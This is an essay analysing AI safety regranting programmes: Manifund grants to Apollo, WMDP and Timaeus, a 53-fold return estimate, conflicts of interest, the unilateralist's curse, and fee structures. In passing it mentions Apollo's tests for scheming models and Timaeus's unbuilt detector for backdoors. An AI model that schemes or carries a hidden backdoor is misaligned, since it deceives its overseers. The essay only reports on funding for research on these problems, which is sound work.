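Lightspeed probably found a project that large funders had missed when it recommended $75,500 for Adam Shai's "Shai Interpretability Research". *Why I funded PIBBSS* singles out Shai's approach to understanding AI models for praise, along with other results. Palisade Research, by contrast, received $401,627 from Lightspeed and $164,000 from SFF in the same round, so SFF clearly knew about it and Lightspeed's contribution was additional money.

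### Larger grants to known organisations

The case for regranting is weaker when the recipient already has large funders. Apollo Research opened in May 2023 with eight people and raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. From August to December, the regrantors Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch added $335,000. Lightspeed and SFF recommended another $882,500 for Apollo in the second half of the year.

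Apollo has since grown to around forty people, built early tests for scheming and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund counts it among its successes but calls it less exciting than the others because the large funders backed it first. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on the regrant, based on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Even if that guess is right, it only shows Apollo's growth. The regrant may have made little difference, because the other funders might well have covered the $335,000 themselves.

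Apollo was so well known that the regrantors hesitated to fund it. Chen recalls a "game of chicken" in which they all thought Apollo and Timaeus were obviously good but were unsure whose budget should pay, even though separate budgets were meant to make them faster.

The WMDP benchmark also came from a well-supported organisation. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether an AI model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Researchers also use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the project $190,000 in January 2024 to pay consultants to write questions. The project had originally requested $280,000, but $190,000 was all that remained in the regrantors' pool, as Weinberg explained on the Manifund page *Removing hazardous knowledge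 from AIs*.

Manifund presents the grant as support for a PhD student and an undergraduate. They led the research, but the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies that Hendrycks's own centre convened with Scale AI. Hendrycks also advised the project. He was in a good position to know about it, but so were the centre's other donors. SFF had just recommended $893,000 for general support, which the centre could presumably have used for WMDP.

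The benchmark was a success. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which contains 3,668 questions, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The test is also available as *WMDP* in Inspect Evals, a collection hosted by the UK government. This is some of the best independent evidence that a regrant paid for useful work, but large funders also had plenty of opportunity to support the project.

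Aschenbrenner's $200,000 grant for Epoch AI's confidential benchmark is harder to judge. He said Epoch had other funding but none for this project. Richardson wondered whether this meant Epoch's leaders and previous funders valued the project less than its other work. Alternatively, nobody may have asked them to pay for it yet, and outsiders cannot tell which is true.

Richardson also feared that the benchmark could do harm by helping AI companies make their models more capable, since they increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers. He pointed to FrontierMath, an Epoch test that OpenAI had commissioned and could access almost in full. He was unsure whether the new benchmark would have the same effect, since he did not know who would own it or be able to use it.

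Chen saw a pattern in the three grants that Richardson considered poor fits, to Epoch, SaferAI and a new publication from the Center for AI Safety. Each was for $100,000 or more, went to an established organisation that already had plenty of money, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Chen compared them to topping up a company that had already raised a big investment round, and said regrants should be more like the first cheque. He stressed that the grants were not necessarily bad, only poor examples of what regranting does better than LTFF, Open Philanthropy or a direct donation.

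Only part of this pattern helps to identify missed projects. The WMDP grant fits it closely, yet Manifund counts it as a success. Having only one regrantor is also a poor warning sign, since Long had one and Apollo had three. As Richardson argues, support from several regrantors is further evidence that a project is good, but it may also mean that everyone already knows about it. Whether the recipient has or could get other funding is much more informative.

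By that standard, the strongest cases were small grants. Regrantors gave about $81,000 in total to ChinaTalk, Long, Neuronpedia, Bloom and the 2024 survey. They gave $825,000, about ten times as much, to Apollo, WMDP, Epoch and SaferAI. Of those four, only SaferAI has a clear claim to have been out of the largest funder's reach.

### What happened to less celebrated grants?

Manifund chose most of these examples itself. For its 2026 appeal, it asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI tool, to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and presented those ranked first to fifth and eighth as its "top hits". A few of the best from about 200 projects show that regrantors can find good projects, but not how often they do.

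In his review, Richardson picked three grants he liked and three he thought fitted the programme badly. None of the six projects had collapsed or produced nothing, so his review is not evidence about failures. Manifund publishes many grantees' reports but no failure rate. Successes are also easier to follow because organisations that grow tend to publish more about themselves.

Seven other recipients from the early programme give a rougher picture:

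| Recipient | Regrants | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects mentored by Ethan Perez | $400K | No result in Manifund's 2025 or 2026 review |
| MATS | At least $150K | Further grants; a tenth programme by 2026 |
| UK proposal on pathogens and ultraviolet light | $41.7K | No result in either review |
| Lantern Bioworks | $40K | $72,000 from Lightspeed |
| Holly Elmore | About $5.3K | $88,900 from Lightspeed |
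| Review of research on singular learning theory | Small grant | No result in either review |
| Alexa Pan | Small scholarship | No result in either review |

These are not a random sample either, since Manifund or its regrantors had written about nearly all of them. Chen's first weekly report listed the review of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, among the projects Manifund was funding. The review's author had already collected papers on the subject for his master's degree, which made his plan plausible but does not show that it produced a result.

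MATS, Lantern and Elmore all later received more money, which suggests that other people also thought well of them. That support is not fully independent, since Manifund and Lightspeed both relied partly on Tallinn's money. MATS was also hardly a project that large funders had missed.

The other four, including the costly projects that Perez mentored, may have succeeded without Manifund mentioning it.

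## How much did the first grant to Timaeus achieve?

Manifund's case for regranting in 2026 depends heavily on one grant. In August 2023, four regrantors gave about $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues for a six-month research project. The project grew into Timaeus, which announced in June 2026 that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund lists the Timaeus grant first in its appeal to donors, *Regranting in 2026*, and argues that this grant alone makes all the regranting so far worthwhile.

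### From a six-month project to Resolution

Developmental interpretability is an attempt to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. Its central idea is that important structures appear in relatively sudden shifts, called phase transitions, which researchers might detect using singular learning theory.

Hoogland's team planned to look for these shifts in small models whose inner workings other researchers had already mapped. After six months the team would judge whether the approach was worth pursuing. Their Manifund proposal also included a confidential study of whether the work could help companies build more capable AI.

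Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor at MATS, gave the most, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest.

When Timaeus announced its launch that October, it was hiring its first research assistants and had no other funding. It said it could use another $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed soon provided about $455,000 in total.

Timaeus received larger grants in 2025. Manifund reports two from Coefficient Giving, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller figure probably refers to a two-part grant of $1,557,000, which Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, dates to January 2025 in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

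Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, combines Timaeus with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute, including Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of its research on making advanced AI safe.

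According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the $160 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund asks what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup and its donors had bought shares:

1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
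2. Divide this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return.
3. Multiply the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since 2023.

Manifund says it treats all the donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sells the same fraction of itself each year. A round that raises 53 times as much money then implies that the whole organisation is worth 53 times as much.

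The original investors would not get the whole increase, though, because a startup that issues new shares leaves its existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Manifund's calculation leaves out this effect, known as dilution. If Timaeus sold 20% of itself every year, a 2023 investor would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original stake after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. The return would then be about 27-fold, turning the regrantors' $143,000 into $3.9 million, which is less than $5.2 million.

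That correction is not Manifund's. Nor are the other figures in this table, except the $7.6 million. They apply Manifund's method to different assumptions.

| Money credited to Timaeus | Value of the regrants, no dilution | Value if Timaeus sells 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of $160M (Manifund's choice) | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 20% of the $108M base grant | $5.2M | $2.6M |
| 10% of $160M | $3.8M | $2.0M |
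| 50% of $160M | $19.1M | $9.8M |

Another of Manifund's assumptions lowers its result. The regrantors committed their money before SFF did, and earlier investors usually pay less for their shares. If the August grant counts as a separate round in which Timaeus sold 20%, the regrantors' stake would be worth about $13 million, even after dilution in that autumn's SFF round and the three later ones. Reasonable people could therefore put the result well above or well below $5.2 million.

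The choice of 20% matters just as much. Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half the founding team came from Timaeus, but the number of founders from Timaeus does not show what persuaded the funder. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving and does not mention Timaeus. Resolution gives Timaeus more credit, naming the two teams' experience of working together as one of the main reasons for the merger. Neither account gives a reason to choose 20% over 10% or 40%.

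Some of the apparent return also came from a general rise in funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. A hypothetical 2023 investor in either organization would probably have done well too.

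Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out. It defends the choice by arguing that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes can make up for many failures. That is a fair defence of past results, because if one stake really were worth more than the whole budget, the programme would be ahead even if every other grant had achieved nothing. Comparing the stake with the full $5.2 million is also slightly unfair to the early regrantors, because much of that money went to projects that have had only a year or two to develop. Even $3.9 million is a good result compared with the $1.92 million regranted in 2023. But like Manifund's other top hits, the grant is a poor guide to how often regrantors succeed.

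### Has the research succeeded?

Even a correct figure for the return would measure only money raised. The $160 million will pay for research that Resolution has mostly not done yet, and Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail.

Timaeus's earlier work better shows what the regrantors' money achieved. Richardson concluded that the team had confirmed the importance of phase transitions and shown that developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, though he said he was not well placed to judge the research himself. Timaeus was more cautious in its 2024 request for more money, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. It reported finding sharp transitions in simple models. Larger models changed less abruptly, but still developed in stages that the usual measures of training progress could miss.

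The team found these stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how much a model's internal settings must change before its behaviour changes meaningfully. By the end of 2024 they had solved the engineering problems of applying it to models with billions of parameters. They had less success with some of the practical uses they proposed, and never built their planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input), although other researchers succeeded with a closely related method.

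Adam Gleave, who supported the 2024 request, was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team and produced research. He was more cautious about the theory, because he had seen other elegant mathematical approaches explain little about real networks. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland rented space from his organisation. His praise is therefore not fully independent, which makes his doubts more telling.

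The original $143,000 grant was meant only to show whether the approach deserved further work, and it seems to have done that at a reasonable price. It is still unknown whether the approach will make advanced AI safer.

### What would have happened without the grant?

Hoogland told Richardson that the grant was the team's first funding for research and let them "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". He was also "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in winning later money from SFF and others, who could see on Manifund's website who was backing the work and why. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway.

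Hoogland is the best source on the delay because he knows what his team could have done without the money. He is less able to say why SFF funded him, and SFF's evaluators, who could explain it, have not published their reasons.

There are signs that SFF and Lightspeed would have noticed the work without Manifund. The team had already applied to both. SFF's table shows a $20,000 speculation grant to the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, which Hoogland's team had run that year. The same table lists $50,900 from Lightspeed for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". The recipient was probably Liam Carroll, then an independent researcher, who later joined Timaeus. Lightspeed awarded $31,900 of this in its first tranche, so at least one of its evaluators liked the research programme before the extra money arrived.

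The grant's most likely effect was to let Timaeus start a few months earlier, in August rather than in late 2023, when SFF's money arrived. If $143,000 covered six months, three months of work cost about $72,000. Even if SFF would have paid for the same work later, the regrantors' money was not wasted, because SFF's grant could then pay for the next stage.

Manifund argues that a few months could be worth far more than that. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If so little time separates the companies, a safety project that starts three months sooner might have results ready when they matter most.

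This holds only if the head start lasts. If every later stage of Timaeus's growth also came three months sooner, the gain would be three more months of work by a much larger organisation before the critical period, worth millions of dollars at Resolution's scale. If something else determined the timing of the later stages, most of the gain would disappear. Resolution attributes its timing to the rapid improvement of AI coding tools since late 2025 and to recent progress in AI mathematics. It also needed Irving and his colleagues to leave the institute. A slower start for Timaeus in 2023 would not have delayed the AI progress or the departures, so Resolution might well have opened at the same time with a slightly less experienced team from Timaeus.

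The grant could still have been worth a great deal if there was a small chance that Timaeus would not have formed without it. If that chance was 5%, an illustrative figure, and we accept Manifund's 20% share, the expected gain was 5% of $32 million, or $1.6 million, which is eleven times what the regrantors gave. However, Coefficient Giving would presumably have found another use for the $32 million. If that use were 90% as good, the gain would fall to $160,000, close to the size of the grant.

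The grant's impact depends mainly on how good the alternative would have been. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits it more than money does, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If the field lacks capable teams, helping one to form could add much more than the illustration suggests, because the money might otherwise have sat unspent or gone to much weaker work. But such a shortage also makes it important what the researchers would have done without the grant. Hoogland and his colleagues might have done similar work at a university or another organisation, and nobody has tried to estimate how much would have been lost.

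### Should large funders repay early ones?

The four regrantors got nothing back when Coefficient Giving funded Resolution. Manifund thinks this is a general fault in philanthropy, where people who make excellent early donations rarely gain much influence over later ones. In an impact market, donors would hold stakes in the good a project does and could sell them to later funders. Manifund imagines the regrantors selling their stake in Timaeus at the merger and putting the proceeds into new projects. They might have received the $7.6 million, but only if someone had been willing to pay it, and no such buyer exists.

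A reader who replied to Manifund (2026) suggested a simpler arrangement, in which a small funder would pay for a project quickly and a large funder that later supported the same project would reimburse the small one. For example, if a group received $50,000 from a small funder and later $500,000 from Coefficient Giving, $50,000 of the second grant would go to the small funder.

The reader recalled an SFF evaluator writing that they were less willing to fund projects that Coefficient Giving would probably support anyway. This is a form of donor chicken. Repayment would reverse the incentive, because the projects most likely to attract Coefficient Giving would be the cheapest to support. The reader thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and achieve more with each dollar.

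Using the January 2025 grants to Timaeus to repay the regrantors' $143,000 would have taken only about 9% of those grants, and the regrantors could have spent the money again about eighteen months after they first gave it. Timaeus would have borne the cost unless the large funder had increased its funding to cover the repayment.

Repayment without profit would not keep a small fund going for long. If large funders later supported half of its projects by value, a fund with $1 million would get $500,000 back, then $250,000, and so on. It would make $2 million of grants before running out, twice what the donor gave. Unlike SFF's speculation grants, this arrangement gives the fund no extra reward for an exceptional choice. According to a commenter on the same post, Lightcone Commons seems to plan a more modest version of speculation grants that by default restores the grantor's budget without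 increasing it.

A harder problem is that repayment would encourage small funders to back whatever large funders like. Regrantors who backed SaferAI could not have hoped for repayment from Open Philanthropy, whose money SaferAI could not accept. Another reply on Manifund's post proposed repaying anyone who had funded an excellent project, whether or not they had taken part in a particular scheme. That would include projects that large funders had ignored, but someone would have to judge which projects were excellent and find the money.

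Resolution's base grant includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on outside alignment research and on shared services that it relies on. The plan does not include paying back the first donors to Timaeus.

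## What can go wrong when one person can approve a grant?

Committees are slow partly because their members check one another. A member with a personal stake in a project can abstain, and the others can outvote someone who has misjudged it. A Manifund regrantor can approve a grant without anyone else's agreement, so any checking has to come from the regrantor, Manifund's short review or people who read the website.

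### Grants within a regrantor's own circle

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to the centre's new online publication, AI Frontiers. The Manifund proposal, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists him first among three team members. The money was for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. Hendrycks's whole statement on conflicts of interest was "I will be advising this project", and his explanation for the size of the grant was "I reviewed a budget." He was the publication's editor-in-chief soon after it launched in 2025.

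The grant did not break Manifund's written rule. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects and promises "more scrutiny" before it pays. It doesn't explain what the scrutiny involves or require a second regrantor to agree.

Richardson thought the grant was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who give Hendrycks a budget presumably want him to find good work outside his own centre, since they could give to the centre directly. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and that his $190,000 grant for the WMDP benchmark would be a fairer example because it was similar and had had time to show results.

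Manifund has since listed WMDP among its best grants, which supports Hendrycks's view that the money was well spent. But Richardson's complaint would stand even if AI Frontiers became a great success. Hendrycks's centre also convened the WMDP project, so the $440,000 from the two grants went to work that donors could have supported without a regrantor.

Manifund had faced a similar complaint at its launch, over the $50,000 budgets that Chen and Weinberg took for themselves. In the comments on the announcement, an anonymous reader objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker and was in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they had just married, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that he had told the main donor about the budgets in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she hadn't wanted the budget at first. She argued that the money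 would otherwise have sat in a bank account, and that making grants had shown her how to improve the website. Another reader thought $10,000 would have been enough for that.

Most conflicts are less obvious, as when Hubinger funded his former student Hoogland. In 2025 and 2026, Nanda gave $7,000 to support the software of Decode Research, whose co-founder Bloom he had supervised. He also gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which presumably came from his group of MATS researchers. Regrantors mostly decide for themselves how much to disclose. When Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed on the website that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects. Larsen added a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 grant to Lightcone.

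A ban on funding former students and colleagues would stop regrantors from using much of what they know. Richardson called Hubinger's support for Hoogland the "sweet spot" for regranting because it drew on private knowledge that donors lacked. A regrantor who stands to gain from a grant can pass the project to someone else, as Becker did when he told Kleinwaks about the biosecurity proposal that Becker could not fund. Hendrycks could have done the same with AI Frontiers without much delay.

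### The most optimistic person decides

A regrantor with no personal stake can still fund something harmful by mistake, and adding more regrantors makes this more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take the same action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each judges the action's value with some error, so a harmful action goes ahead if even one person overestimates it badly enough. In one of the paper's examples, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia before 1859, when one landowner brought a dozen or two and started a plague that ruined large areas of farmland.

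In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and *N* people each estimate it with an independent random error. *F* is the probability that an error falls below a given size. The chance that at least one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is:

*P = 1 − F(−V)^N*

Suppose a grant would do harm, with *V* = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. The formula gives these results for larger groups:

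| People who can each approve the grant | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 13, as in Manifund's 2025 programme | 89% |
| 40, about the number of SFF's speculation grantors in 2025 | 99.9% |

If the same 13 people took a majority vote, they would approve the grant only about 0.2% of the time.

Voting takes time, but people acting alone can reduce the risk of harmful grants by setting a higher bar. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four people should fund a project only when they estimate its value to be at least 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of the harmful grant from 50% to about 9%. A good grant with a value of +1 would be made about 94% of the time, down from almost always.

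The reasoning behind the higher bar is that a regrantor's decision matters only if nobody else would fund the project, and the others may have had good reasons to decline. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who take this into account largely avoid the problem, although they still make more mistakes than a majority vote would. This reasoning is hard to apply on Manifund, because a dozen regrantors may have read an unfunded proposal and declined it, or none may have read it.

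The model also leaves out local knowledge, since it assumes that everyone is equally well informed. A regrantor who has worked with an applicant may be right when twelve strangers are wrong. Acting alone is also not always bad in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. They also describe the opposite error, in which any one person can block something good. SFF's refusal to pay speculation grants to advocacy organisations may have been such an error, if Habryka's account is right.

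For most regrants, the worst likely outcome is a few thousand wasted dollars. The danger is greater when the work could help someone do damage. In the 2025 cycle, Becker gave $41,000 for research on AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and three regrantors gave $29,000 for work on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons inside language models. Both projects could make AI safer, and there is no sign that either did harm, but either could do harm if carried out carelessly.

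Manifund's legal checks would stop a political donation or an illegal project, but they probably wouldn't stop lawful research that sped up dangerous AI capabilities. Richardson worried that the confidential Epoch benchmark might do this. Manifund's staff could veto such research, but they say they often lack the expertise to judge it.

### Do several regrantors mean several opinions?

Regrantors often add money to a project that someone they respect has already backed. Manifund presents this as a benefit and reports that Weinberg and Kidd added to the first Timaeus grant because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Their names made the project look more thoroughly checked than it was. In the example above, if 12 of the 13 voters copied the first, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, as often as one voter alone.

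In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker recalls that other regrantors agreed with or deferred to his reasoning on four projects, including Elmore's campaign and ChinaTalk, which eased his early doubts about his own judgement. Their support was stronger evidence that they trusted him than that he was right.

Regrantors seem to have judged Forethought, the largest project of the 2025 cycle, more independently. Five of them gave it a total of $365,000 in February 2026. Manifund's dashboard lists grants from newest to oldest, and Nanda's $200,000 appears to have come first. Perez gave $100,000 and said Forethought had raised research topics that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. He had used the work, so his support doesn't depend on Nanda's. Alexandra Bates gave $50,000, praised Forethought's strategy research and thought it was "at least somewhat funding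 constrained". Mangla and Kidd gave $15,000 between them, and the dashboard shows no reasons for their grants.

Perez's comment, and to some extent Bates's, therefore confirm that Forethought does useful work. They are weaker evidence that it needed regrantors, because a large funder should easily find an organisation that several experts already admire.

A regrantor who approves a grant alone can also draw on other people's opinions. Becker was the only regrantor behind Lyptus Research's $150,000, but he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. Larsen asked several people he trusted before supporting the acausal research project. A few good references from people who know the work may be more useful than the same number of extra regrantors who have read one another's comments.

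Copying also keeps the money within one network. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund's wish list for 2026, includes a category for people who would connect Manifund to other fields, countries and age groups, and says the list could use more of them.

### Busy regrantors and missing results

The three grants that Richardson considered poor fits all came from extremely busy regrantors. Chen still defended recruiting such people, arguing that they are usually busy because they are competent and well connected. Their names also help Manifund raise money, though he did not want to give that too much weight.

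Manifund gave its first regrantors little reason to spend more time checking projects. They were volunteers, partly because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments to regrantors had created bad incentives. But an unpaid regrantor gets nothing extra for checking a project for ten hours instead of ten minutes.

The same gap exists after grants are paid. At the launch, a commenter who had worked with LTFF suggested hiring someone full-time to investigate applicants, keep in touch with grantees and do simple evaluations. Chen was open to the idea, but Manifund's review of 2023 still found little contact after most payments.

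This weakens one of the main arguments for regranting. Manifund compares its programme to a prediction market, which becomes more accurate over time because good forecasters gain more influence. But everyone can see who was right in a prediction market because every bet is settled, and Manifund has no comparable way to settle a grant. SFF asks later evaluators to score its speculation grants before it refills the budgets. Manifund's donors can also raise a regrantor's budget, but they often have only the regrantor's reasons and a few famous successes to judge by.

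### Does publishing the grants help?

Manifund relies on publicity for much of its accountability. It expected public grants to attract useful criticism and build a record for each regrantor. Becker's experience suggests that publicity can also improve decisions before a grant is made. He gave more thought to his regrants than to his earlier private donations, partly because he had more money to lose but mostly because he felt responsible for the projects and didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers.

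Publicity also exposed the conflict over AI Frontiers. Richardson could criticise the grant because the website showed Hendrycks's role and his one-line disclosure. Richardson's criticism came after AI Frontiers had launched, so it could only influence later grants.

Other funders can also use the information, as Open Philanthropy did with the 2024 survey of AI safety research and SFF may have done with Timaeus. In the programme's first week, Chen reported seven new small donors and a top place on Hacker News, a popular technology forum.

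Some people don't want this attention. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that LTFF paid 141 grants worth about $5.4 million over those eleven months. They count 25 grantees (about 18%) who asked the fund to anonymise its public reports of their grants, which totalled $790,251 (about 15% of the money). The share who want anonymity may be higher than among researchers in general, since Manifund sends applicants who need privacy to LTFF.

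Commenters on Manifund's launch post worried that personal details, such as medical expenses, would turn up in web searches. One pointed out that this would harm someone with a rare name far more than someone named John Smith. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private except dangerous information, though he put the chance of changing course within a year at about 30%. In January 2026, Manifund's rules still made all grants public.

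Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information as a first defence against one person's mistaken optimism, but they note that the information itself may be dangerous. A regrantor considering a project that involves dangerous information would have to keep it from many of the people who could spot a mistake, even though outside criticism is most useful for such projects.

Public criticism can also strain relationships in a field where funders and researchers know one another. The reader who questioned Weinberg's budget posted anonymously and left out names, but others still found the comment hurtful. Becker posted critical comments under his own name and found that regranting changed few of his relationships. Someone who depends on a grantee's laboratory for a job or a collaboration might be less willing to criticize openly. Evaluators in the S-process discuss applications privately, which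 probably makes it easier to be blunt, but outsiders learn much less from them.

For 68 of Lightspeed's 95 awards, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still listed both the purpose and the receiving charity as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement" in January 2026, more than two years after the round. Those awards totaled about $4.7 million, nearly half of Lightspeed's money. The announcement seems never to have appeared. Lightspeed's team later acknowledged that it should have published its own table but had treated this as a lower priority.

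The awards include $244,500 for "Wang AI Safety Research" and $191,000 for "Carey AI Safety Research". The table doesn't show what either researcher planned to do, which evaluators favoured the work or whether any of them had a conflict of interest.

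## What do these programmes cost, and can they handle more money?

### Why Lightspeed ran only once

Lightspeed gave away almost $10 million in 2023 and never ran again. When Hepburn asked why, Habryka replied that one of the main obstacles was getting funding for Lightspeed itself.

Lightspeed's five evaluators received $20,000 each. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of staff time at Lightcone Infrastructure, much of it his own. He took no salary because he gave Lightcone more than it would have paid him, so a salary would only have increased his taxes. But he thought an extra year of his time was worth about $700,000 to Lightcone. He concluded that running Lightspeed again would require roughly $500,000 a year.

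That is about 5% of the $9.62 million Lightspeed recommended in 2023. It would have been 9% if only the first tranche of $5.67 million had arrived. The second tranche came after the evaluators had done most of their work, so giving it away probably added little cost. The team has to recruit evaluators and read the applications whether a round distributes $5 million or $20 million.

These fixed costs take up a larger share of small grants. Spread over Lightspeed's 95 awards, $500,000 comes to about $5,300 each. That is 5% of Lightspeed's average award, but it would be 14% of LTFF's earlier average grant and 39% of the average Manifund regrant. The Centre for Effective Altruism had the same problem with an earlier scheme, EA Grants. It spent about 740 staff hours distributing £500,000 and expected to spend another 100. Using a rough guess from someone at Open Philanthropy, the centre calculated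 that the foundation could have given away the same sum in about 25 hours, because its grants were much larger. Much of the centre's time had gone into setting up systems, so a second round should have taken less time.

Habryka found no donor to cover Lightspeed's costs. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would pay only for LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to hand out millions of dollars. Donors tend to wait for each other to cover running costs, as they do with projects, because every donor benefits from a shared round but would rather someone else paid the staff.

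### What does a 5% fee cover?

Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, charges donors for this work by adding 5% to their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. Very large donors pay lower rates. Manifund also asks for 5%, but as a contribution to its running costs, and none of it goes to regrantors.

| | Lightspeed, 2023 | Manifund, 2025 cycle | Lightcone Commons, one round |
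|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $9.62M | About $2M | About $20M expected |
| Running costs or fee | About $500K, by Habryka's estimate | About $100K | About $1M |
| Part paid to people choosing grants | $100K | None | $400K |

Manifund's share would pay for roughly one employee. Its regrantors work for free, which keeps it low. If the 13 regrantors had each spent the recommended five hours a month over the 15-month cycle, they would have worked 975 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, their time would have cost another $97,500, doubling the total to nearly 10% of the grants. Senior researchers at AI companies could charge much more, though some regrantors certainly worked fewer hours than recommended.

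Donors and applicants also spend time that no fee covers. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka estimates that donors who bring an evaluator they already trust might need only two or three hours per round, while those choosing among unfamiliar evaluators should allow about ten hours and those who want to pick projects themselves about fifty. He expected each Lightspeed application to take one to two hours to write, so the 600 applications would have taken 600 to 1,200 hours in total. About five-sixths of the applications received no funding.

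Paid evaluators may also do a lot of unpaid work. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes his latest round as an SFF evaluator. SFF plans for about 30 hours of work, but Mowshowitz has always spent more, sometimes several times as much. The round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter, so 30 hours would have allowed nine minutes for each, with no time for discussion. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load.

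### How Lightcone Commons differs from Lightspeed

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process again, but Habryka plans to run a round every three months instead of just one. At 3%, the platform needs about $17 million in grants to earn the $500,000 he once wanted for Lightspeed. One round of the expected size would reach that total, though four rounds a year will cost more to run than one.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. These were the tentative contributions when it opened:

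| Donor | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if other donors gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3M and $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200K |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100K |

Tallinn's share of this $24.3 million was about 41%, so the round depended on him less than Lightspeed had. His condition also gave other donors a reason not to hold back. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the others would have offered about $9.3 million, just short of what Tallinn required.

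Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, so a project that Coefficient Giving has turned down or never seen can now seek his funding through different evaluators. He planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Donors can read the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit anything, and can change their contributions or withdraw until the end of the round. Once every donor has approved the final list, they have two months to pay. Habryka says he will permanently bar anyone who doesn't pay.

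Evaluators have more freedom than in SFF's rounds. They don't have to read every application or attend meetings, and they can recommend people who never applied. They can also see recent applications to LTFF and Manifund, so someone who posted a proposal on Manifund might get money from Lightcone Commons without writing another one. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, plans to ignore subjects outside his main interests.

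Specialising should save time, but it makes the first sorting of applications more important. Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives, give it ratings of one to five stars and tag it by subject. A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but with hundreds of applications to choose from, many will probably start with the highest-rated ones.

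Habryka also personally selects the evaluators, except for those whom donors bring with them, and he is one himself. He had confirmed seven for the first round, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lightcone Commons has more independent donors than Lightspeed had, but the evaluators still come largely from circles Habryka knows well.

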